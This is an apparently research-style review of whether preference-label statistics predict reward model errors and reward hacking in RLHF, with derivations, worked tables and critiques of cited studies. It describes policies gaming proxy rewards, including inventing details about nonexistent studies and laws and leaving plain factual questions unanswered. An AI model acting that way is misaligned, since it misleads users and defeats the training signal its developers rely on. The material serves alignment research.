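# Predicting reward model failure and reward hacking from the statistics of preference labels

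## From preference labels to reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about their answers. Annotators compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. The annotators are often people, though another language model can do the job for less money. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model being trained, called the policy, until its answers score highly.

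A reward model reproduces the judgements it was trained on imperfectly, and optimising a policy hard for a high score tends to expose the errors. The policy may end up with long, neatly formatted or confidently wrong answers that score well but are no better than its earlier ones, or are worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation, and they usually discover it only after a training run. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed about 320 GPU-days to train the larger of their two summarisation policies. The labels are available well before then, so developers could repair the data first if simple statistics, such as how often annotators disagree or how much longer the chosen answers are than the rejected ones, showed where the reward model will err and whether a policy will exploit the errors.

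### How labels become a score

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. The feedback consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one an annotator judged better. Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, which is much of the method's appeal. Stiennon and colleagues took Reddit posts, gathered summaries of each from several sources (the current policy, the initial one, the original poster, some baselines) and sent pairs of summaries to hired labelers. They released 64,832 comparisons. On a checked subset, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another 73% of the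 time.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, minimising the loss

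$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the chosen and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected answer of pair $i$. If the reward model puts a pair in the right order by two points, that pair adds 0.13 to the sum; in the wrong order by two points, it adds 2.13. Only differences between scores enter. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, raising every score by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged.

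Developers mostly grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that it ranks the same way as the label. This accuracy means little without a reference point, because labels conflict. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

### How optimisation uses the score

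Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model: sample n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by sampling answers, scoring them, and shifting the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the full reward is

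$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the answer's probability under the current policy, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. An answer that training has made ten times as likely loses $2.3\beta$ of reward. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, measured in nats. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model learned from.

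Best-of-n has a KL distance too, at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 4.5 nats for n = 256. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning required a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for comparable progress. In their runs, the KL penalty also had no benefit beyond that of stopping early, though they suspected that this result depended on training settings.

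Testing whether optimisation helped requires a measure of quality other than the score being optimised. The optimised score is called the proxy reward, and the better measure is called the gold reward. Human judgement would be the obvious gold standard, but collecting it at every stage of every run costs too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. True quality is then known exactly, but only because it is defined as another model's output. How well such a model substitutes for human judgement varies. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) averaged two gold reward models and checked the result against two language-model judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with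 it on 85% and 86% of calibration pairs.

### Errors on given answers and errors under optimisation

A label statistic might predict reward model error or reward hacking. A reward model makes an error when it ranks a pair of existing answers in the wrong order. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation produces new answers that raise the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy with falling independent quality as its working sign of overoptimisation, but notes that an exploit may also be present from the start or leave quality unchanged.

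A reward model can have low error and still be heavily hacked. Suppose that one answer in a thousand has a flaw to which the reward model always gives its top score, and that the reward model is right about everything else. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed answer, so pairwise accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But best-of-256 has a 23% chance of drawing at least one flawed answer, and it picks a flawed answer whenever it draws one. Reinforcement learning can go further and make the flaw common. Raising its frequency from one in a thousand to one in two takes a KL distance of about 2.8 nats. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.005$, at which the penalty for that shift is 0.014 points of reward. This is negligible if scores have a standard deviation of one.

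According to Liu and colleagues, what matters is the reward model's error on the answers that optimisation selects, which can be large even when its average error over the observed comparisons is small. These answers also change during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answer that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. In an early case, Stiennon and colleagues found that under heavy optimisation against an earlier version of their reward model, its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

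*Rent-Seeking Language Models* compares two reward models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2, that were trained on pairs from the same pool and selected to have the same pairwise accuracy, 0.798. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama-based one did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The amount of hacking did not follow accuracy either. The share of the proxy gain not matched by the gold reward was 41% and 43% for policies built on Qwen and 61% and 66% for policies built on Llama, so it depended more on the policy than on the reward model. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen-based reward model was trained on 3,000 pairs and the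 Llama-based one on 20,000. Still, it is hard to see how any statistic of the shared pool could have predicted both outcomes.

Broader comparisons give similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 even for improved versions of the accuracy measure, and was negative in some settings. This is partly because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model if the model's scores for the policy's answers barely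 differ.

Accuracy still has some value. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with the same validation loss to be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of the combination of model size and data that produced the loss, and they found some weak evidence for this. But a label statistic that predicts accuracy does not necessarily predict reward hacking.

### Four families of label statistics

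A label statistic is any quantity that one can compute from the preference data before optimising a policy. The candidates fall into four families.

Label noise is the share of labels that contradict the true order of quality, while label variance is how much annotators disagree about a single pair. Noise may be random, like a slip of attention, or systematic, which means tied to some pattern in the answers. As an example of systematic noise, Casper and colleagues note that annotators may all come to favour evasive answers when the instructions stress that an answer must satisfy certain constraints. More votes reduce random noise: if each annotator errs independently on 20% of pairs, the majority of three errs on about 10%. But a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that annotators share, and their unanimity may make the label look reliable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language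 Models* (2025) reports that hacking also occurred with noiseless labels, though it was less marked.

Quality spread is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidate answers to one prompt. It limits how much selection can improve quality, because choosing among equally good answers achieves nothing. A given amount of noise is also larger relative to a smaller spread.

Feature skew is how much more often a feature such as length or list formatting occurs in chosen than in rejected answers. A reward model trained on skewed labels may reward the feature instead of quality. When small edits improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. Such a bias can also have causes other than skew in the labels. In the common pool of *Rent-Seeking Language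 Models*, the shorter answer was chosen in 55.6% of pairs, yet one group of policies' answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens (word fragments) during training.

The last family is size and coverage, meaning how many pairs there are and how well their answers represent those the optimised policy will produce. Coverage can matter independently of the number of labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared two summarisation policies. One was trained against a reward model that kept receiving comparisons of the improving policy's answers, the other against a reward model trained only on comparisons of the original model's answers. Labelers preferred the policy with the refreshed data 71% of the time. For style tasks, data from the original model worked about as well as refreshed data.

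That size, noise and spread are separate quantities is plain from a bound by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their simplified model, with normally distributed gold rewards, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of the gold rewards, $K$ the permitted KL distance, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Noise is absent from this ceiling. It enters the gain that they can guarantee, and does so only as a ratio, the noise scale divided by the spread.

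### A small table, and what it leaves out

Consider six invented pairs with three votes each. The majority decides which answer counts as chosen.

| Pair | Votes for and against chosen answer | Label variance | List in chosen | List in rejected | Words in chosen | Words in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–0 | 0 | yes | no | 220 | 140 |
| 2 | 2–1 | 0.22 | yes | no | 180 | 150 |
| 3 | 3–0 | 0 | yes | no | 160 | 90 |
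| 4 | 2–1 | 0.22 | no | yes | 170 | 210 |
| 5 | 3–0 | 0 | no | no | 130 | 100 |
| 6 | 2–1 | 0.22 | yes | yes | 240 | 200 |

If each vote for the chosen answer counts as 1 and each vote against it as 0, the label variance is $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the share of votes in favour. This is zero for a unanimous pair and 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22 for a split one, with a mean of 0.11 over the table. With only three votes per pair, this formula underestimates the disagreement a large crowd would show, and the usual correction multiplies by 3/2, which raises the mean to 0.17. The estimate for any single pair is still very uncertain, because three annotators will vote unanimously one time in four even if annotators overall are evenly split.

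Lists appear in four of the six chosen answers and two of the six rejected ones, so the feature skew is 4/6 − 2/6, or about 33 percentage points. Chosen answers are also longer, averaging 183 words to 148 for rejected ones. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Only pairs 1 to 4 compare an answer that has a list with one that doesn't. The answer with the list was chosen in three of those four pairs, and a fair coin would land heads at least three times in four flips 31% of the time.

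These votes are not enough to measure even the label noise. Three of the eighteen went against the majority, but they may be mistakes or differences in taste, and all three annotators may be wrong about pair 1.

Quality spread is out of reach for a deeper reason. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the true qualities of two answers and $s$ the scale of the annotators' noise. In the version of the Bradley-Terry model that Aouad and colleagues use, the probability of choosing A is

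$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{s}\right).$$

The vote on pair 2 suggests a probability of two thirds, which implies a ratio of quality gap to noise scale of about 0.69. Careful annotators ($s = 1$) would produce this probability for answers 0.69 points apart, and careless annotators ($s = 10$) would produce it for answers 6.9 points apart. Multiplying every quality gap and the noise scale by ten makes the quality spread ten times as large but leaves every probability in the dataset unchanged. A thousand votes per pair would give a precise estimate of the ratio but would not determine the gap and the noise scale separately.

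Ratings on a fixed scale, or a gold reward, can measure how much the answers to a prompt vary in quality. If raters give four answers to one prompt 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of ten, the standard deviation is 0.5; if they give 2, 4, 8 and 10, it is 3.2. Noise in the ratings inflates the standard deviation. Correcting for this requires several people to rate each answer, so that the variance due to their disagreement can be subtracted. Gold rewards come in arbitrary units and must be put on a common scale before datasets can be compared.

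### Three tests of prediction

Claims that a label statistic "predicts" hacking vary considerably in strength. In the weakest kind, researchers train the policies, measure the hacking, and only then look for a statistic that correlates with it. This search can turn up a correlation by chance. If researchers test twenty statistics that are unrelated to hacking and independent of each other, each with a 5% chance of passing a significance test, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

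A ranking that holds on new data is harder to obtain. The researcher uses some datasets to choose the statistic and decide whether higher values predict more or less hacking, then ranks other datasets by expected hacking and checks the order. This removes most of the chance that the statistic ranks datasets correctly only because the researcher tried many statistics. But the researcher can still look at the results before choosing which new datasets to count and at what point in training to measure hacking.

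Fixing a forecast before the run also removes that room. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for the gold reward from best-of-n data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, fixed all their forecasts before 54 training runs. They ranked changes to a reward model by how far they expected the proxy reward to diverge from the gold reward. Their ranking was nearly perfect over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the order of the deliberately implanted changes had reversed, so such forecasts need a stated horizon. Gao and colleagues extrapolated from gold scores under milder optimisation, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used samples from the current policy and the scores of finished reward models, so neither forecast started from preference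 labels.

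## What noise and quality spread imply for reward model errors

Predicting reward model errors from preference labels requires an account of how often the labels are wrong, and on which pairs. The simplest account combines the true difference in quality between two answers with the noise in an annotator's judgement of that difference, which gives an exact formula for the share of correct labels. Predicting the errors of a fitted reward model from this formula is harder, and theorists disagree about which pairs help most in training.

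### How often a label is right

Let $D$ be the true quality difference in a pair, and suppose that over the dataset it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $t$. For two independent draws from the same policy, $t$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the quality spread. The annotator perceives $D+E$, where $E$ is independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$, and chooses whichever answer seems better. The label is then correct with probability

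$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{t}{s}\right).$$

We can see why by plotting $D/t$ and $E/s$ as the coordinates of a point, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The label is wrong only if the noise has the opposite sign from the true difference and is larger in magnitude. The points that meet this condition fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arctan(t/s)$. The share of wrong labels is the combined angle of the wedges divided by $2\pi$.

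| $t/s$ | Correct labels | Pairs on which two annotators agree | Measured accuracy of a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 52% | 57% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| 3 | 90% | 86% | 86% |

These figures are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured. The agreement rate, $\tfrac12 + \arcsin\!\big(t^2/(t^2+s^2)\big)/\pi$, assumes that both annotators are equally noisy and err independently. The last column assumes a reward model whose score differences contain independent normal errors with standard deviation $t/3$. Labelers agreed on 66.9% of pairs of news summaries in the data of Stiennon and colleagues. If these assumptions held there, the ratio was about 1 and one label in four was wrong.

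Noise of this size makes reward models hard to tell apart. At a ratio of 1, a perfect reward model would match 75% of held-out labels, and one that misorders a tenth of pairs would match 73%. But wrong labels are more common on pairs that are close in quality, where they do less harm. At the same ratio, the average quality gap is $0.47t$ among wrongly labelled pairs and $0.91t$ among correctly labelled ones.

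The share of wrong labels depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread in quality differences. *ABC-Align* (2026) generates simulated labels in this way, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and describes roughly 30% of its pairs as ambiguous. But the quality differences in its set-up have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the formula gives a wrong-label share of only 2.5%.

### Agreement reveals only a ratio

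Agreement over a whole dataset determines only the ratio $t/s$, just as votes on a single pair cannot separate the quality gap from the annotators' noise. Careless annotators with varied answers ($s = t = 3$) therefore agree as often as careful annotators with near-equal answers ($s = t = 0.5$). Using a perfect score to pick the best of 16 answers would raise quality by 3.7 points in the varied dataset but by only 0.6 points in the near-equal one. Better instructions might help the careless annotators, but the careful ones need answers that differ more in quality.

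Holding either annotator noise or the spread in answer quality fixed recovers part of the missing information. If two groups of annotators label the same pairs, their agreement rates show how noisy one group is relative to the other. If one group labels two sets of answers with equal care, the rates show which set varies more in quality and by what factor.

An average can also hide differences between pairs. Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Suppose half of a dataset has a ratio of 3, which makes its labels good, and the other half has a ratio of 0.25, which makes its labels nearly worthless. Overall, 74% of the labels are correct, almost the same as in a dataset with a ratio of 1 throughout.

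The formula also assumes that labelers rarely make mistakes when the quality gap is wide, but they can misread an instruction or click the wrong button at any gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, compares two simulated teachers. One errs mainly on close comparisons, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the other flips its labels at a fixed rate of 10% or 15%, however obvious the right answer is. Adding 10% random flips to a dataset with a ratio of 3 would lower agreement from 86% to 73%, and the formula would then give a ratio of about 1.4.

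Random flips affect the fitted scores in a similar way. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, the probability of choosing the better answer falls from $p$ to $p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon$, which is closer to one half but still above it if $\epsilon$ is below one half. With enough data, the reward model should therefore rank answers correctly but underestimate the score gaps between them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons of assistant answers. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while the average score gap shrank steadily as more labels were flipped. The gap had halved at 16% flipped for one model and at 33% for another. Small score gaps can therefore result from noisy labels, near-equal answers or both.

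### Comparing answers to different prompts

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) generalizes the argument. Each answer has a fixed utility (the paper's term for true quality), and each annotator adds a personal bias to it before choosing. The randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry model, and if they are normal, it gives Thurstone's 1927 model. Much of the theory requires neither distribution, only that the probability of a correct label is an increasing function $\xi(\Delta)$ of the absolute utility gap $\Delta$, starting at one half for a tie and never exceeding one.

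To get numbers, they set $\xi(\Delta) = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ measures the annotator's skill, and assume that utilities for one prompt are normal with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The share of correct labels then depends only on the product $\beta\sigma_x$, so they call skill and spread "always coupled". For a product of 1 they report 67.5% correct labels. This seems to be a mistake, because the figure matches a utility gap with variance $\sigma_x^2$, while the gap between two independent answers has variance $2\sigma_x^2$. The corrected variance gives about 72.5%. The arctan formula gives 71% for normal noise with the same standard deviation as the logistic noise, so the shape of the noise matters little here.

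Their simulations allow a rough check of the formula. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. When the formula is fitted to the 38% at $\beta = 0.5$, it predicts 4% at $\beta = 10$. This supports the assumption about how utility gaps are distributed, but it doesn't test the assumption about annotators, because the simulated annotators followed the sigmoid by design.

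If wider gaps in quality make labels more reliable, developers could widen them by asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Some prompts get better answers than others, which adds to the variation within each prompt. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, pairing across prompts multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{2}$. This raises the share of correct labels from 75% to 80% when $t$ starts at 1. Sun and colleagues prove that pairing across prompts cannot reduce the average share of correct labels, provided that utilities have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape for every prompt and that $\xi$ rises ever more slowly as the gap grows.

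The proof also requires the same $\xi$ for both kinds of comparison. People would have to compare a recipe with a piece of tax advice as reliably as they compare two recipes with the same utility gap, which is doubtful. Part of the added gap is also of little use. The probabilities of same-prompt choices depend only on score differences, so raising all scores for one prompt by a constant doesn't change them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It doesn't change the best-of-n winner either. A label can therefore be correct because one question is easier to answer than another, while providing little information about which answer to either question is best.

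In the experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs nevertheless produced larger gains in gold reward under best-of-500 than those trained on same-prompt pairs. This held across six language models and two datasets, with 40,000 labels at $\beta = 1$. The annotator was a gold reward model with added noise, so its scores were comparable across prompts by construction, and human annotators might not do as well.

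In a further experiment, the researchers varied the quality spread directly by scoring ten answers per prompt with the gold reward model and pairing either the middle two or the best and worst. Same-prompt training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a reward model that improved the gold reward at all, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank when the best and worst answers were paired. Randomly drawn pairs had average quality gaps close to those of the middle pairs, so two answers from the same policy may normally be nearly equal in quality.

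### From wrong labels to a wrong reward model

A reward model can be more accurate than its labels because it pools evidence from many pairs. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions, which corresponds to $t/s$ of about 0.57. The achievable reward still grew along the trend from the noiseless runs, though it followed it slightly less closely. Their theory for noisy labels predicts the same trend, but only with more comparisons, and they suspect that the extra samples average out the noise. The share of wrong labels therefore predicts little unless the number of labels is also known.

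General guarantees are much weaker than that result. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces the annotators' choices almost perfectly must also order true utilities well. But even for a model that matches 99% of labels, the strongest guarantee the theorem can give is that at least 60% of pairs are ordered correctly, and that requires annotators to be at least 97% reliable on practically every pair. When a quarter of the labels are random errors, no model can match more than 75% of fresh labels, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how well the model orders pairs.

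### The Preference Difference theorem

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, look at the training loss instead. Let $\Delta$ now be the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. With one label per pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which they call the empirical loss. If many annotators labelled the pair, a share $p$ would prefer the chosen answer and $1-p$ the other. Averaging the losses for the two possible labels with those weights gives what they call the expected loss. Closing the gap between the two by collecting more labels would be expensive because, by their count, estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels for an evenly split pair.

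For one pair, the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by $(1-p)\Delta$. The mean squared error over a dataset is thus the average of $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$, which the paper rewrites as

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The bracketed term shrinks when $p$ is high on average and varies little. Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with large and consistent score gaps bring the empirical loss closer to the expected loss. They define the Preference Difference (PD) of a pair as $|\Delta|$ and propose using it to filter training data.

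The rewriting is invalid because an average of products equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated, and $p$ is a function of $\Delta$. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 4. The formula gives an error of 1.0, while the direct average is 0.003. If every pair instead has a gap of 2, the mean gap is the same, but the direct average rises to 0.057, about twenty times as large, so removing the variance increases the error here. Ties contribute no error, since $\Delta$ is zero, and the error of a single pair grows until the gap reaches about 1.3.

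The derivation also assumes that $p$ is at least one half, meaning that the chosen answer always has the higher score. This excludes the wrong labels that the derivation is meant to account for. If labels instead follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the average squared discrepancy of a pair is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, which is largest when the gap $\Delta$ is about 2.4. The discrepancy averages to zero, so it is random error, although the paper calls it a bias. The variance of its mean over $N$ independent pairs is proportional to $1/N$, which is consistent with the finding that more comparisons compensate for noise.

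The selection experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Lin and colleagues fitted an initial reward model to HH-RLHF, computed each pair's PD from that model's scores, and retrained on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained policies against the new reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the human-chosen ones in the test set. The table gives the win rates at each method's best subset size.

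| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share of pairs kept (widest gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

With 512 test prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, and choosing the best subset size after testing inflates the results somewhat. The gains for the two larger models still look too big to be due to chance. A variant that trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, improved from 66.8% to 73.6%.

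A simpler explanation than the theorem is that the filter removes pairs whose labels are mostly noise. When GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each, it was unanimous on more than half of those in the top fifth by PD and on fewer than 40% of those in the bottom fifth. In the top fifth, it also matched 83% of the original labels. The experiments cannot show whether consistency matters, because the filter raised the mean gap and lowered its variance at the same time. Filtering left the reward models' accuracy on test pairs about the same, but raised the average probability they assigned to the labels, which mainly reflects confidence.

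PD also comes from a model fitted to the labels it is meant to screen, so filtering by PD selects on that model's errors. Because PD is an absolute value, the filter keeps pairs even when the initial model confidently contradicts their label. Performance also generally declined as the share of pairs retained fell from 60% to 40%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

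### What easy pairs leave untaught

That decline points to the main argument against wide gaps. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), who also recommended cross-prompt pairs, compare labelling an obvious pair to watching a world chess champion play a beginner. The result is almost certain in advance, so we learn little from it about either player's skill. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, a pair contributes $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the answers' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a tie, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.007 for a gap of 5.

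If only the scale of the reward is unknown, the Fisher information of a pair is proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, the same expression as the average squared discrepancy between the two losses in the Preference Difference theorem. Pairs chosen to make that discrepancy small would therefore give the least information about the scale.

Sun and colleagues run into the same tension within one paper. Their bound on the reward model's error converts choice probabilities into score differences, which multiplies an error in a probability $p$ by roughly $1/(p(1-p))$. This factor is about 4 for a tie and 100 for a pair with $p = 0.99$. They advise comparing answers that are relatively close in reward.

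In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) direct labels to near-ties because they aim to order every pair correctly. If the plausible range for a score difference lies wholly above zero, the order is settled, and more labels for that pair are wasted even if the range is wide. If the range includes zero, the pair needs more labels even if the range is narrow. The range's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving the gap between two scores roughly quadruples the labels required. Zhao and Jun also object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best answer, because it may do so and still misorder the second and third.

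This may be compatible with the failure of the middle-ranked pairs because near-ties differ among themselves. Two answers may be almost equal because their text is nearly the same, so their features barely differ and a label carries almost no information. But they may also be almost equal when one is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but vague, and then a label helps show how much accuracy matters relative to tone. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairing answers with very different features and only moderate differences in reward. They tested eight selection rules, including ones that pick the widest predicted gaps and the nearest ties, on two datasets and three language models. Two rules from classical experimental design performed best.

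Close distinctions matter more as a policy improves, because its answers may become more alike in quality. The arctan formula also applies to the reward model, with its error in place of the annotator's noise. A reward model whose error is a third of the typical quality gap in its training pairs orders 90% of such pairs correctly. If the policy's answers later differ only a quarter as much in quality and the error stays the same, the reward model orders 70% of them correctly. A held-out set filtered to keep only pairs with wide quality gaps would not reveal this drop, because the filter removes the close pairs needed to detect it.

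## When reward model errors become reward hacking

A reward model's errors can slow a policy's improvement or make its answers worse, depending on which answers the errors favour. One kind of error, which is unrelated to answer quality, is simple enough to trace through to its effect on the policy.

### Independent errors waste optimisation

Let the proxy reward of an answer be $r = q + e$, its true quality plus an independent error. For any one prompt, both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ (the quality spread) and $\sigma_e$. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for $n = 16$. Best-of-n then raises the proxy reward by $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$ on average. Part of this gain is luck, because the top score can come from a good answer or from a large error. Quality and error contribute in proportion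 to their variances, so the gain in true quality is

$$m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\;\times\;\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2} \;=\; \frac{m_n\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

The table gives the results for best-of-16 when $\sigma_e = 1$.

| Quality spread | Proxy gain | True gain | Share of proxy gain that is real | True gain with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% | 1.77 |
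| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 20% | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 6% | 0.44 |

Narrowing the spread to a quarter of its original size cuts the true gain by more than nine-tenths. With perfect scores, the gain would still fall by three-quarters. The rest of the loss occurs because the choice depends more often on scoring errors.

In this model, true quality never declines, no matter how many answers best-of-n samples. At a quality spread of 0.25, choosing the best of 16 answers raises the proxy by 1.82 points but true quality by only 0.11. With 1,000 answers, the true gain rises to 0.20. Gao and colleagues call this gap regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They point out that if this were the only effect, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy. Their own gold reward curves turned downwards, so there was another effect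 too. A small quality spread therefore predicts wasted optimisation rather than harm, though the two can look alike at first on a chart because the proxy rises while quality stays nearly flat.

Reinforcement learning behaves similarly if it reaches its optimum. With proxy reward $r$ and a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta) = \exp(q/\beta)\exp(e/\beta)$. If the error $e$ is independent of the quality $q$, the factor $\exp(e/\beta)$ doesn't change the distribution of quality. At a given $\beta$, the policy is then as good as one trained on the gold reward, and the errors only increase its KL distance from the starting policy.

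### Heavy-tailed errors

That argument fails if extreme errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from it.

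For example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t \ge 1$. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average proxy reward at a KL distance of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives an answer with an error above a million one time in 100,000 gains the same 15 points at 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a distance of 0.15 nats could raise their average by at most 0.55. The two policies that exploit the heavy tail incur very little KL penalty, and their true quality is close to the starting policy's because they almost always behave as it does.

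Kwa and colleagues also study accepting only answers that score above a threshold. If error and quality are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, the average quality of accepted answers returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. If both were normally distributed, a very high score would usually mean that both were fairly high, but with a heavy-tailed error it usually comes from the error alone. Average quality can therefore rise at first and then fall, but the fall only undoes the earlier gain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the outcome "benign" when the goal has the heavier tail, "weak" when further optimisation becomes useless, and "strong" when further optimisation lowers the expected goal.

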